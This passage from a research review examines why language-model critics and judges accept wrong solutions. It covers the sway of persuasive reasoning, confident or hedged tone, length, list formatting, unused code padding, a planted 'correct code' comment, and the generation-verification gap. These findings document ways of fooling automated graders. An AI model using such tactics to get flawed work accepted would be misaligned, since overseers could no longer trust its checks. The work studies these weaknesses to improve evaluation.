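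The request for caution recovered about 6 of the 16 points lost. Two of the smaller Gemma models account for about three quarters of that average gain, but they also rejected more correct solutions. Gemma 3-12B's false rejection rate rose from 9.8 to 24.8 percent. The instruction mostly made these models stricter again without improving their checking.

The instruction to solve the question first was unlikely to work, because the same prompt told critics to output only the letter of their verdict, so they couldn't write out a solution. A better test would have the critic write down its own answer before giving a verdict. This could also help show whether the critic and generator make the same mistakes.

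### Explanations sway critics more when checking is hard

If the surface-cue account is right, surface cues should matter most when a critic cannot check the answer. Two further experiments with JUPE support this. In one, GPT-5.4 mini wrote deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions, which the critics themselves answered correctly 93.2 percent of the time. Persuasive explanations lowered the critics' rejection rate for the wrong answers from 84 to 77 percent, a smaller drop than the 12.5 points in the main set. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which answered all 70 questions correctly, rejected 6.2 points fewer wrong answers when it saw a persuasive explanation.

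The other experiment replaced the image with a blank one for eleven of the critics, so they had nothing to check the answer against. Plain explanations then lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by 22.8 points, from 59.9 to 37.1 percent. With the real image, the drop for the same critics was 16.9 points. The drops are harder to compare because the rates started from different levels, but the shift in $c$ is also larger with the blank image (about −0.6 compared with −0.5).

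### What a chain of reasoning does to weak and strong critics

Tu and colleagues tested critics on general-knowledge questions, where the prompt contains nothing that could refute a wrong answer and a critic can use only its own memory and whatever the generator writes. They compared verdicts on the answer alone with verdicts on the answer plus the long chain of intermediate thoughts that a reasoning model produces before answering. Critics had to say "certain" if they were sure that the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so a rejection may only mean that the critic had doubts.

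For one question, the generator has to identify the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". It first places the song on the wrong album, then names Amanda Kessel and adds details about her connection to the band. The reference answer is Lisa Stelly. Tu and colleagues point out that each step in the reasoning chain fits the one before it, although the chain goes wrong at the start.

The paper's "overconfidence" score gives false acceptances as a share of all answers. The table divides this score by the share of answers that were wrong, and converts false rejections in the same way. The table covers Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Each cell gives the rate without the chain of reasoning, then the rate with it.

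| Generator | Critic | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 23% → 91% | 26% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 17% → 87% | 6% → 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% → 94% | 22% → 2% |
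| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% → 63% | 8% → 22% |

Seeing the reasoning of the small generator, Qwen3-8B, made the weak critic far more lenient. The same happened in mathematics. On 70 correct and 70 wrong solutions to MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-8B accepted 53 percent of the wrong ones without the reasoning and 84 percent with it. GPT-4o accepted 1 percent without it and 9 percent with it.

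Tu and colleagues conclude that strong critics can sometimes use reasoning as evidence. When Qwen3-8B generated the answers, seeing its reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on Natural Questions from 75.8 to 84.0 percent and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 63.4 to 76.2 percent. But 77 percent of the answers were wrong, so a critic could gain accuracy just by rejecting more answers, whether right or wrong.

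That seems to be what happened. Claude Sonnet 4.5's $c$ rose from −0.4 to +0.6, while its $d'$ fell from 1.9 to 1.6. DeepSeek-V3.1's $c$ rose from −0.6 to about zero, and its $d'$ fell from 1.5 to 1.4. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 also became stricter with no gain in $d'$. Only about 120 or 130 of the answers in each set were correct, so the small falls in $d'$ may be noise, but there is no evidence here that strong critics got better at telling right from wrong. They may have noticed weak reasoning and marked down correct answers along with wrong ones.

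DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning had a much stronger effect. GPT-4o accepted only 17 percent of its wrong answers when shown the answers alone, but 87 percent when it also saw the reasoning. Its $d'$ fell from 2.5 to 0.7, so GPT-4o did not just lower its bar for acceptance, as in JUPE, but largely lost the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well organized even when it is wrong, but they did not measure this. The lack of other evidence in the prompt may also matter. In JUPE, a critic that read a false description could still look at the image, whereas here GPT-4o could check the generator's confident recollection only against its own.

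### Breaking up the reasoning

To find out which features of the reasoning matter, Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant statements to it, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They call this a disruption of fluency, but it disrupts coherence, since each added sentence is itself fluent. They then made some or all of the statements false.

With natural reasoning, Qwen3-8B accepted 91.0 percent of all answers. With true statements at the start of the reasoning, it accepted 61.0 percent, about the same as when it saw no reasoning (63.0 percent). With all the statements false, it accepted 47.6 percent. True statements lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 48.6 to 18.4 percent and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4 to 1.0 percent. Llama-3.1-8B's rate hardly changed. Statements at the end of the reasoning mostly lowered acceptance less than statements at the start. Making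 more of the statements false did not consistently lower acceptance further, and GPT-4o accepted more answers when every statement was false than when only one was.

These figures show that incoherence makes critics less likely to accept a solution, which fits the result for mismatched explanations in JUPE. They do not show whether critics became better at catching errors, because the acceptance rates combine correct and wrong answers. About 45 percent of the answers were correct, so DeepSeek-V3.1, which accepted 1 percent, must have rejected nearly all the correct ones. A stray remark about the Earth's orbit, like the mismatched text, also gives a critic fair reason to wonder whether the generator malfunctioned.

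### Sounding sure

Tone is easier to isolate than coherence, because a writer can add "I'm certain" or "I'm not sure" to an answer without changing its content. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests the effect of tone on critics. It contains 2,000 answers by GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing, each in a neutral, a confident and a hedged version. The critics were models of that period, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

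Llama-3-8B accepted GPT-4's answers most often when they were worded neutrally. In neutral wording, it accepted 95.0 percent of the correct answers and 53.2 percent of the wrong ones. Assured wording lowered these figures to 90.1 and 38.4 percent, and hedged wording lowered them to 47.8 and 12.8 percent. Llama-3-70B showed the same order with much smaller gaps, accepting 32.1 percent of the wrong answers in neutral wording, 26.3 percent in assured wording and 23.8 percent in hedged wording.

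Some of the penalty for assurance may come from clumsy phrasing, such as "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds" in a companion test. Even so, the results suggest that tone explains little of the ordinary acceptance of wrong solutions, because a neutral statement already gets full credit. Tone matters mainly when a generator expresses doubt, which counts against its correct answers as well as its wrong ones.

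EMBER's critics could compare answers with a reference, so a hedge gave them no further evidence about which answer was right. The defence of surface cues as useful evidence is therefore weak here. Some hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", could be read as refusals to answer, but human judges who saw the same material based their verdicts on correctness.

Later work has mostly compared confident wording with hedged or ordinary wording on tasks with no right answer to look up. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had models assess job interviews with the same technical content in a hedged and a confident version. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model found at least basic competence in 2 of 11 hedged interviews and 7 of 11 confident ones. The samples are tiny, and without a neutral version the study can't show whether confidence helped or hedging hurt. *Faithful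 or Fabricated?* (2026) made one candidate's wording more assertive and measured how far outcomes moved toward that candidate. The probability shifted by 0.04 to 0.11 under the ordinary judging procedure, by 0.02 or less under another, and by 0.08 to 0.14 under a third, so susceptibility to tone depends on the judging procedure as well as the model.

Newer models are not clearly less prone to such biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests of bias, only some of them related to tone. The median critic from 2026 changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

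### When more detail breeds suspicion

In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, critics were stricter when the argument for an answer sounded more thorough. Five critics gave 4,551 verdicts on 19 tasks like the request for a French restaurant in Nashville. The experiment kept the recommendation and customer reviews fixed and varied the trace, which is the generator's account of its own steps. Critics saw either no trace, a four-step summary, a detailed walkthrough of every requirement, or a walkthrough with an added claim that the generator had double-checked the requirement that the wrong recommendation breaks.

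Critics rejected 99.3 percent of the wrong recommendations when no trace was shown and 100 percent with the most elaborate trace. In 98.1 percent of these rejections, they named the requirement that the recommendation broke, so they were not just rejecting everything. But when the reviews were not labeled by restaurant, critics rejected 39 percent of correct recommendations with no trace and 60 percent with the most elaborate one. With acceptance as the positive response, $c$ rose from 0.94 to 1.58, while $d'$ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7.

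Most of the change came from three open models. Qwen3-Next-80B's false rejection rate rose from 58 to 96 percent, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 rose by 8 and 11 percentage points. Qwen3-Next-80B's average reported confidence was almost the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9). Length alone does not explain the pattern, since the longest trace had no greater effect than the detailed one.

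The critics' stated reasons suggest how a trace can lead them to reject a correct solution. In about 60 percent of false rejections with unlabelled reviews, the critic's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Once the researchers labelled the reviews, this reason disappeared and false rejections became less common, but for the three open models they still increased as traces became more elaborate. Gemma 3-27B's false rejection rate rose from 5 to 30 percent. In about half of the remaining false rejections, the critic treated a requirement as unmet because no review confirmed it. A detailed trace contains more claims that such a critic could find unconfirmed.

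The opposite results can be explained by how easily a critic could see that a wrong answer was wrong. In the restaurant tasks, the page always included a review that contradicted the wrong recommendation and was tagged as negative. In JUPE, the image held the contrary evidence, but the critics often failed to read it, answering only 52 percent of the main questions correctly on average. In the general-knowledge questions, the prompt contained no contrary evidence. A convincing argument seems to sway critics when refuting it would take work, but not when the refutation is in plain sight. The smaller effect on JUPE's easy questions and the larger one with blank images fit this explanation.

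The experiments also differ in other ways that could explain the reversal. Chen and colleagues told their critics that they were independent quality-control reviewers and that the assistant was sometimes wrong, whereas JUPE simply asked its critics whether the answer was correct. In the traces, the generator also mostly claimed to have checked things, without giving reasons. Such claims resemble JUPE's vacuous explanations, which also made critics slightly stricter. Perhaps critics accept an answer more readily when it comes with specific support and less readily when it comes with empty assurance, whatever evidence they can see.

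Near-perfect detection does not prove that traces never push critics toward acceptance. If a trace had lowered the bar for acceptance as much as JUPE's explanations did, detection would have fallen only from 99.3 to about 98 percent, which is easy to miss. The increase in false rejections is better evidence that the bar rose. Chen and colleagues did not test errors that the visible evidence fails to expose, which they call the natural next test.

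A critic can establish the relevant fact for itself and still give a verdict that contradicts it. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two critics inspected a database after an agent had moved its contents, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One of them had also received a false note from an earlier screening, presented as an expert's. It deferred to the note and failed the run, scoring it 0.70, while the other critic scored it 0.99. The note relied on authority and pushed toward rejection, so the example does not show that a persuasive argument can get a visibly wrong solution accepted.

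## Do length and formatting win acceptance?

Length and layout might sway a critic, even though a writer can change them without changing the argument. Judges that compare two responses often favour the longer or more neatly formatted one. But a critic that accepts or rejects a single solution has a different task, so this preference may not explain why it accepts wrong solutions.

### Length in comparisons

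AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models, made length bias widely known. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with a baseline model's responses. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its response. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the win rate can change greatly with response length. Compared with its own ordinary responses, the baseline model won 22.9 percent of the time when asked to be concise and 64.3 percent when asked for as much detail as possible.

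To correct for this, they fitted a regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \text{logistic}\!\left(M + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{\sigma}\right) + I\right).$$

Here $M$ reflects how good the model is relative to the baseline, $I$ accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the two responses, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference. $\phi$ measures how much length matters, and the tanh makes each further increase in length count for less. Setting $\Delta L$ to zero estimates the win rate at equal length. With this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent, and the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and one based on human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

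The regression removes any advantage that comes with length, even when a longer response wins because it answers more of the question. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, therefore split quality into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in a response. GPT-4's detailed responses beat its ordinary ones, which beat its concise ones. But repeating the same response three times lowered its win rate, and so did filling a response with broad, unrelated details. The judge seems to have rewarded what the extra words contained, although it may have marked down the repeated response because the repetition looked like a malfunction.

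Hu and colleagues define desirability as the probability that a judge will accept a response, and assume that this probability does not depend on length. If they are right, length affects which response a judge prefers but not whether the judge accepts a response. Their experiments recorded only choices between two responses, so they did not test this assumption.

The preference for length also varies between models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared responses with expanded versions and found that Gemini and Llama judges favoured the longer one, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude slightly favoured the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). When the shorter response was a truncated version of a complete one, all the judges usually chose the complete one.

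### Lists are popular with people too

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured the preferences of four reward models and three chat models acting as judges for length and layout. They took 100 questions people had asked chatbots and had GPT-4o rewrite each response to exaggerate one feature, such as wordiness or the use of a list. They report an 89.5 percent preference for responses with a list and 60.1 percent for wordy ones.

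People liked the lists as well. On layout, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters only about 15 percent of the time. In a sample of the reward models' training data, raters chose the response with a list 65.5 percent of the time when the other response had none. Further training against lists made the reward models agree slightly less with people. So a reward model's strong preference for lists can accurately reflect what readers like without indicating whether the content is correct.

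The length test has a different weakness, which is that the wordy versions may also contain more information. In one example, the original lists improved cardiovascular health, stronger muscles and reduced stress as benefits of exercise. The longer version also gives jogging and cycling as examples, specifies 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. A judge could prefer it for those details.

### Why a preference may not carry over to a verdict

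A slight preference for length can decide a comparison between two equally good responses, but it changes the verdict on a single response only when that response was already close to the threshold for acceptance. The invented lenient critic from earlier accepts 75 percent of wrong solutions. If padding a solution added 0.2 standard deviations to the apparent evidence that it is correct, this could decide nearly every choice between a padded and an unpadded copy of the same solution, but it would raise the false acceptance rate only from 75 to about 81 percent.

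In experiments, judges were less biased toward wordy or elaborate text when they scored responses one at a time. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that comparing two outputs strengthens judges' preference for wordy text. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested four open models as judges by rewriting the less preferred response in each pair in denser, more elaborate language and asking the judge again. The judge switched to the rewritten response in 35.2 percent of direct comparisons. When it scored each response separately from 1 to 7, the rewriting reversed the order in only 9.25 percent of cases.

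The second figure does not estimate how many accept-or-reject verdicts would change, because a score can rise without overtaking the other response's score, and the threshold for acceptance could lie anywhere on the scale. The rewriting changed vocabulary as well as length. The direct comparisons may also have exaggerated weak preferences. On a separate set of responses designed to be equally good, judges declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of comparisons, but gave identical scores in 85 to 93 percent of cases when they scored the responses separately.

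### Long solutions come from hard problems

Comparisons do have the advantage that both responses answer the same question, so its difficulty cannot explain why the longer one wins. Difficulty can be the explanation when critics judge solutions to different problems one at a time. Harder problems tend to draw longer solutions, more of which are wrong, and the errors may also be harder to find. Length can then predict acceptance without influencing it.

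In a hypothetical example, a critic judges 200 wrong solutions. Regardless of length, it accepts 30 percent of the wrong solutions to easy problems and 70 percent of those to hard problems.

| Problems | Short solutions accepted | Long solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 24 of 80 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Hard | 14 of 20 (70%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| All | 38 of 100 (38%) | 62 of 100 (62%) |

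Within each level of difficulty, length makes no difference, although long solutions seem to fool the critic if you look only at the last row.

Problem difficulty can also make a critic look biased against length among correct solutions. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, critics rejected correct responses to the hardest problems far more often than correct responses to the easiest. If the correct responses to hard problems were also longer, length would have predicted rejection.

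Length can also cause rejection directly, because a longer solution has more steps to object to. Suppose a critic has an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly objecting to each correct step, and rejects a solution after one objection. It would accept 82 percent of correct solutions with 10 steps ($0.98^{10}$) but only 45 percent of those with 40 ($0.98^{40}$). On the other hand, a critic with limited attention may overlook more errors in a longer solution.

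Real critics do object to sound steps. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) had GPT-5-mini judge nearly 600,000 individual steps in mathematical solutions. It called 83.1 percent of them sound, while human experts called 91.3 percent sound. It was 14.8 points too strict on steps that carried out a computation, and it became stricter towards the end of a solution. If one objection were enough for rejection, a critic this strict would probably reject long solutions more often than short ones. But GPT-5-mini judged only single steps, so these results do not show how length affects the verdict on a whole solution.

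### Padding the same wrong program

A better test is to lengthen a wrong solution without changing what it does and check whether the verdict changes. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, using programs submitted to beginners' programming contests. For each of five programming languages, they collected 200 problems, each with one correct and one wrong program. They removed all comments from the programs, then inserted functions that the programs never used. Critics reasoned about each program before judging it.

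The most detailed results are for Gemini 2.0 Flash judging Python programs.

| Unused functions added | Length of wrong programs, relative to the original | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 36.5% | 20.3% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 43.2% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 39.7% | 17.2% |
| 4 | 2.8 | 50.3% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 4.1 | 55.1% | 11.8% |
| 8 | 5.4 | 53.4% | 10.7% |

Adding eight unused functions raised the false acceptance rate by about 17 points and nearly halved the false rejection rate. The critic's $d'$ stayed at about 1.2, while its $c$ fell from −0.24 to −0.66, a shift about as large as the average that plausible explanations caused in JUPE. The padding did more than hide bugs, since the critic also rejected fewer correct programs. The critic may have taken the extra code as a good sign, or it may have examined the original code less closely and so raised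 fewer objections, both valid and invalid.

Length may not be what caused the effect, though. The added functions came from programs that had solved other contest problems, so the padding was competent code. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not separate length from apparent complexity. Adding a single unused function also had no consistent effect across critics. On Python programs, it lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate by 7.0 points for correct programs and 4.1 points for wrong ones.

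Lengthening variable names also tests the effect of length, because it adds characters but no code. Replacing meaningful names with random strings of 24 letters raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's false acceptance rate on Python from 36.5 to 48.2 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 19.3 to 31.0 percent. Both critics also accepted more correct programs. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, even random names of two letters made acceptance more likely, and the effect grew with longer names. These results are some of the best evidence that length itself matters, although meaningless names also make code harder to follow, which may cause critics to miss more errors.

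The content of added text seems to matter more than its length. When Moon and colleagues put the comment "correct code" at the top of each program, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 48.2 percent of the wrong Python programs, the same share as with the long variable names. The comment raised Llama-3.1-70B's false acceptance rate from 16.5 to 41.9 percent. In JUPE, by contrast, vacuous explanations made critics slightly stricter despite adding more text.

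### Leniency without length

GPT-4o shows that a critic can be lenient without favouring length. It was nearly neutral about length in *Judging the Judges*, and one unused function made it stricter about Python programs. Even so, it accepted 36.9 percent of the unpadded wrong Python programs and rejected only 15.3 percent of the correct ones. (This also means that GPT-4o is not strict about code in general, as Jin and Chen's results might suggest. Their buggy programs had planted or known defects, while these were people's failed attempts, and the prompts differed too.)

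Length is unlikely to explain most of the acceptance bias. The critics in JUPE accepted more than half of the wrong answers that came with no explanation, where there was little text to be long or well formatted. Padding can make a lenient critic more lenient, but even a fivefold increase in length shifted Gemini 2.0 Flash's $c$ by only 0.42, and ordinary solutions do not contain that much padding. By comparison, the typical critic of student feedback in Jain and colleagues' experiment had a $c$ of about −1.2.

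The evidence that layout wins acceptance is weaker still. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested lists only by having models compare or score responses for quality, and they did not label any response as correct or wrong. To test whether layout wins acceptance, researchers would have to convert a wrong solution from prose into a list without otherwise changing its wording, then record whether critics accept it more often.

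## Are critics unable to tell right from wrong?

Persuasive explanations swayed critics most when an answer was hard to check. This difficulty could be a major cause of acceptance bias, since a critic that cannot find an error has no basis for rejecting the answer. Strong evidence shows that critics often fail to tell right answers from wrong ones, but that failure alone does not explain why most of their errors are false acceptances.

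### Why checking should be easier than solving

Many researchers expect models to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, because for many problems checking takes less work. To check a filled Sudoku grid, you only have to confirm that every row, column and box contains each number once. To fill the grid, you may have to try many combinations, and the known methods become impractically slow as grids get larger. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) expect the same advantage in mathematics, games and tasks where an agent has to reach a stated goal.

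Recalling a fact is different. Someone who doesn't know when a treaty was signed can't check a proposed date by thinking harder.

Freivalds' randomized test checks a matrix product faster than repeating the multiplication. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives it as an example of a check with a known chance of exposing an error. To test whether $AB = C$, the checker chooses a random vector $x$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Bx)$ with $Cx$. For $n \times n$ matrices this takes about $n^2$ operations, compared with $n^3$ for ordinary multiplication. A wrong $C$ passes at most half the time, so it passes ten independent tests less than once in a thousand. A critic that doesn't use the test, or gets the arithmetic wrong, loses this advantage.

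Written proofs can also be hard to check, because they leave out steps that the reader has to supply. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Hard2Verify* that their human experts took 90 minutes on average to grade one model-written solution to a competition problem.

### What the generation-verification gap measures

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the *generation-verification gap* as the improvement that comes from filtering a generator's output with a critic:

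$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

Here $f$ is the generator and $J(f)$ is its average score, such as the share of its answers that are correct. The critic $g$ gives each answer a score $\hat{u}_g$, and $w$ turns that score into a weight. If the critic only accepts or rejects answers, the weight is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, so the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers.

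For a single problem where a share $s$ of the attempts is correct, the gap follows from the critic's two acceptance rates, $H$ for correct attempts and $F$ for wrong ones:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{s(1-s)(H-F)}{sH + (1-s)F}.$$

The gap is positive whenever the critic accepts a larger share of correct attempts than of wrong ones, even if it accepts most of the wrong ones. The gap also differs from the critic's accuracy, as the invented lenient and strict critics from earlier show.

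| Critic | Attempts that are correct | Critic's accuracy | Accepted attempts that are correct | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 60.5% | 56.1% | 6.1 |
| Strict | 50% | 60.5% | 86.2% | 36.2 |
| Lenient | 90% | 88.9% | 92.0% | 2.0 |
| Strict | 90% | 32.1% | 98.3% | 8.3 |
| Accepts everything | 90% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 |

A generator that is right 99 percent of the time can gain at most one percentage point from filtering. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, the improvement on each problem divided by the room left for improvement.

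The tests of both gaps used models from 2023 and 2024 that had not gone through preference training. The smallest models gained nothing from filtering their own answers to mathematics problems, although they solved some of the problems. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8 percent of small Sudoku puzzles, and filtering added 17 percentage points, but smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing. Checking a Sudoku grid is easy in principle, but a model must still apply the rules reliably.

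### Recognizing a fact and recalling it

On Natural Questions, a set of search-engine questions, Song and colleagues found gaps below one point for Qwen-2 models of every size. They suggest that producing and checking a fact both depend on whether the model learned it in training.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each, all written as statements rather than questions. Every model became able to judge a proposed answer before it could produce the answer itself. In most models, the gap between the two abilities shrank with further training as both levelled off. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognize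 them declined more slowly.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because the models had seen the relevant facts often enough for both abilities to level off. But the largest model answered only 41 percent of the questions correctly, so this explanation holds only if the model knew most facts either very well or not at all. The choice of wrong answers may matter more. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers, including wrong ones that it found likely. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, which a model may find easier to reject.

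They also tested commercial models on S&P 500 closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. They made the wrong statements by altering true ones, for example by changing a closing price by up to 2 percent. The table averages the error rates over the three subjects, so its $d'$ values are approximate.

| Critic | Reasoning effort | Wrong statements accepted | Correct statements rejected | $d'$ |
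|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | Low | 36% | 18% | 1.3 |
| GPT 5.4 | Medium | 39% | 10% | 1.6 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Low | 46% | 29% | 0.7 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Medium | 57% | 9% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 17% | 18% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Medium | 16% | 14% | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Low | 44% | 22% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Medium | 37% | 37% | 0.7 |

With more reasoning, GPT 5.4 mini got better at telling correct statements from wrong ones but also accepted more of the wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost its bias toward acceptance but got slightly worse at telling them apart. A critic's ability to tell right from wrong can therefore change independently of its bias.

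For these models, Davidson and colleagues calculate the gap by subtracting the share of questions a model answers correctly from its accuracy as a critic. A large gap can be misleading. At low effort, GPT 5.4 nano has the largest gap, 39 points, because it answered almost no questions correctly. As a critic, it judged 39 percent of statements correctly, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

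One of their experiments shows how partial knowledge can make a model more likely to accept a wrong answer. The researchers taught the models an invented fact, then trained them on a version with a new answer. The models then produced the new answer, but accepted both answers when asked to judge them. The new training sentences contained no statement that the old answer was wrong.

The commercial models showed a milder form of this with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. When asked whether a song held a certain position in a given week, they were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that position a week earlier or later than if it was a random top-ten song. The models may associate the song with the position but not with the date.

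### Competition proofs

The hardest test of critics here is Hard2Verify, which uses 80 problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, divided into 1,860 steps. Experts judged 1,080 of the steps correct. Pandit and colleagues had 29 critics, all from 2025 or earlier, judge the same steps without a reference solution.

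Every critic accepted a larger share of the wrong steps than it rejected of the correct ones. Seven of them show the range.

| Critic | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.3% | 5.7% | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4% | 11.9% | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| o4-mini | 47.7% | 2.5% | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.3% | 2.5% | 1.8 | −1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 1.8% | 1.0 | −1.6 |
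| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.9% | 1.6% | 0.9 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.8% | 15.6% | −0.1 | −1.1 |

Critics clearly accept some wrong steps because they can't tell them from correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B could not separate the two at all, and the critics that accepted the most wrong steps tended to be weaker at mathematics. But o4-mini accepted more than twice as many wrong steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though their $d'$ was about the same, because o4-mini had a lower threshold for accepting a step.

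The grading rule makes the step-level rates look worse. A step that builds on an earlier error counts as wrong even if its own logic is sound, so missing one error may count as several false acceptances. Judging whole solutions avoids this problem. Pandit and colleagues count a solution as accepted only if the critic accepts every step, and by this measure GPT-4.1 still accepted 79.7 percent of the wrong solutions.

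However, GPT-5 accepted only 6.3 percent of the wrong solutions and rejected 14.3 percent of the correct ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro also leaned toward rejection on whole solutions. Both critics leaned toward acceptance on single steps. The results differ because one objection is enough to reject a whole solution.

A critic can also reject a wrong solution without finding what is wrong with it. GPT-5 rejected 93.7 percent of wrong solutions when Pandit and colleagues had it judge each step, but when they asked it to name the first incorrect step, it was right for 62.7 percent. The prompts differed, and GPT-5 may sometimes have found a later error, but its rejection rate probably overstates how well it identified the mistakes.

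Some accepted steps contained gaps in the argument rather than false statements. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking was easier than solving for the three models that wrote the solutions. They compared each model's solve rate (the share of its own steps that were correct) with its verification rate (the share of those steps it judged correctly). The verification rate was higher on nearly all problems.

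This is weak evidence that the models could check proofs well. A critic that accepts every step is right about all the correct ones, so its verification rate equals the solve rate. A critic can exceed that rate by catching a few errors without rejecting many correct steps. Across all three generators' solutions, 58 percent of the steps were correct, and GPT-4.1 judged about 63 percent of the steps correctly even though it caught only 14 percent of the wrong ones.

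Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its balanced F1 score as a critic (the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct steps and on wrong steps) from 61.5 to 74.6. But taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments by gpt-oss-20B gave almost no improvement. Critics' inability to tell right from wrong steps therefore seems to come partly from superficial checking.

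### Why inability has no direction

If a critic cannot tell correct solutions from wrong ones, it accepts the same share of both. Its false acceptance and false rejection rates then add up to 100 percent, but the split could be 50 and 50, 95 and 5, or 5 and 95.

Even a mild expectation can decide the split. Suppose a critic expects a share $s$ of solutions to be correct and wants to make as few errors as possible. With the two equally wide bell curves used earlier, its best criterion is

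$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-s}{s}.$$

As $d'$ falls, the critic's verdicts depend less on the evidence from each solution and more on the share of solutions it expects to be correct. The table shows the resulting error rates for a critic that expects 70 percent to be correct and one that expects 30 percent.

| $d'$ | Expects 70% correct: wrong accepted / correct rejected | Expects 30% correct: wrong accepted / correct rejected |
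|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% / 8% | 8% / 28% |
| 1 | 64% / 9% | 9% / 64% |
| 0.5 | 93% / 3% | 3% / 93% |

So a critic that can't tell right from wrong can turn a slight lean in either direction into a strong one. This doesn't show that language models set their threshold for accepting a solution by estimating how many solutions are correct. They may instead accept whenever they find no flaw.

The Hard2Verify results fit the idea that critics have some such lean. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 90 percent of the wrong steps and rejected fewer than 2 percent of the correct ones. If weaker critics differed only in having a lower $d'$, with the bar halfway between the two curves, both error rates would rise together. With its $d'$ of 0.9, Llama-3.3-70B would then have accepted about a third of the wrong steps and rejected about a third of the correct ones.

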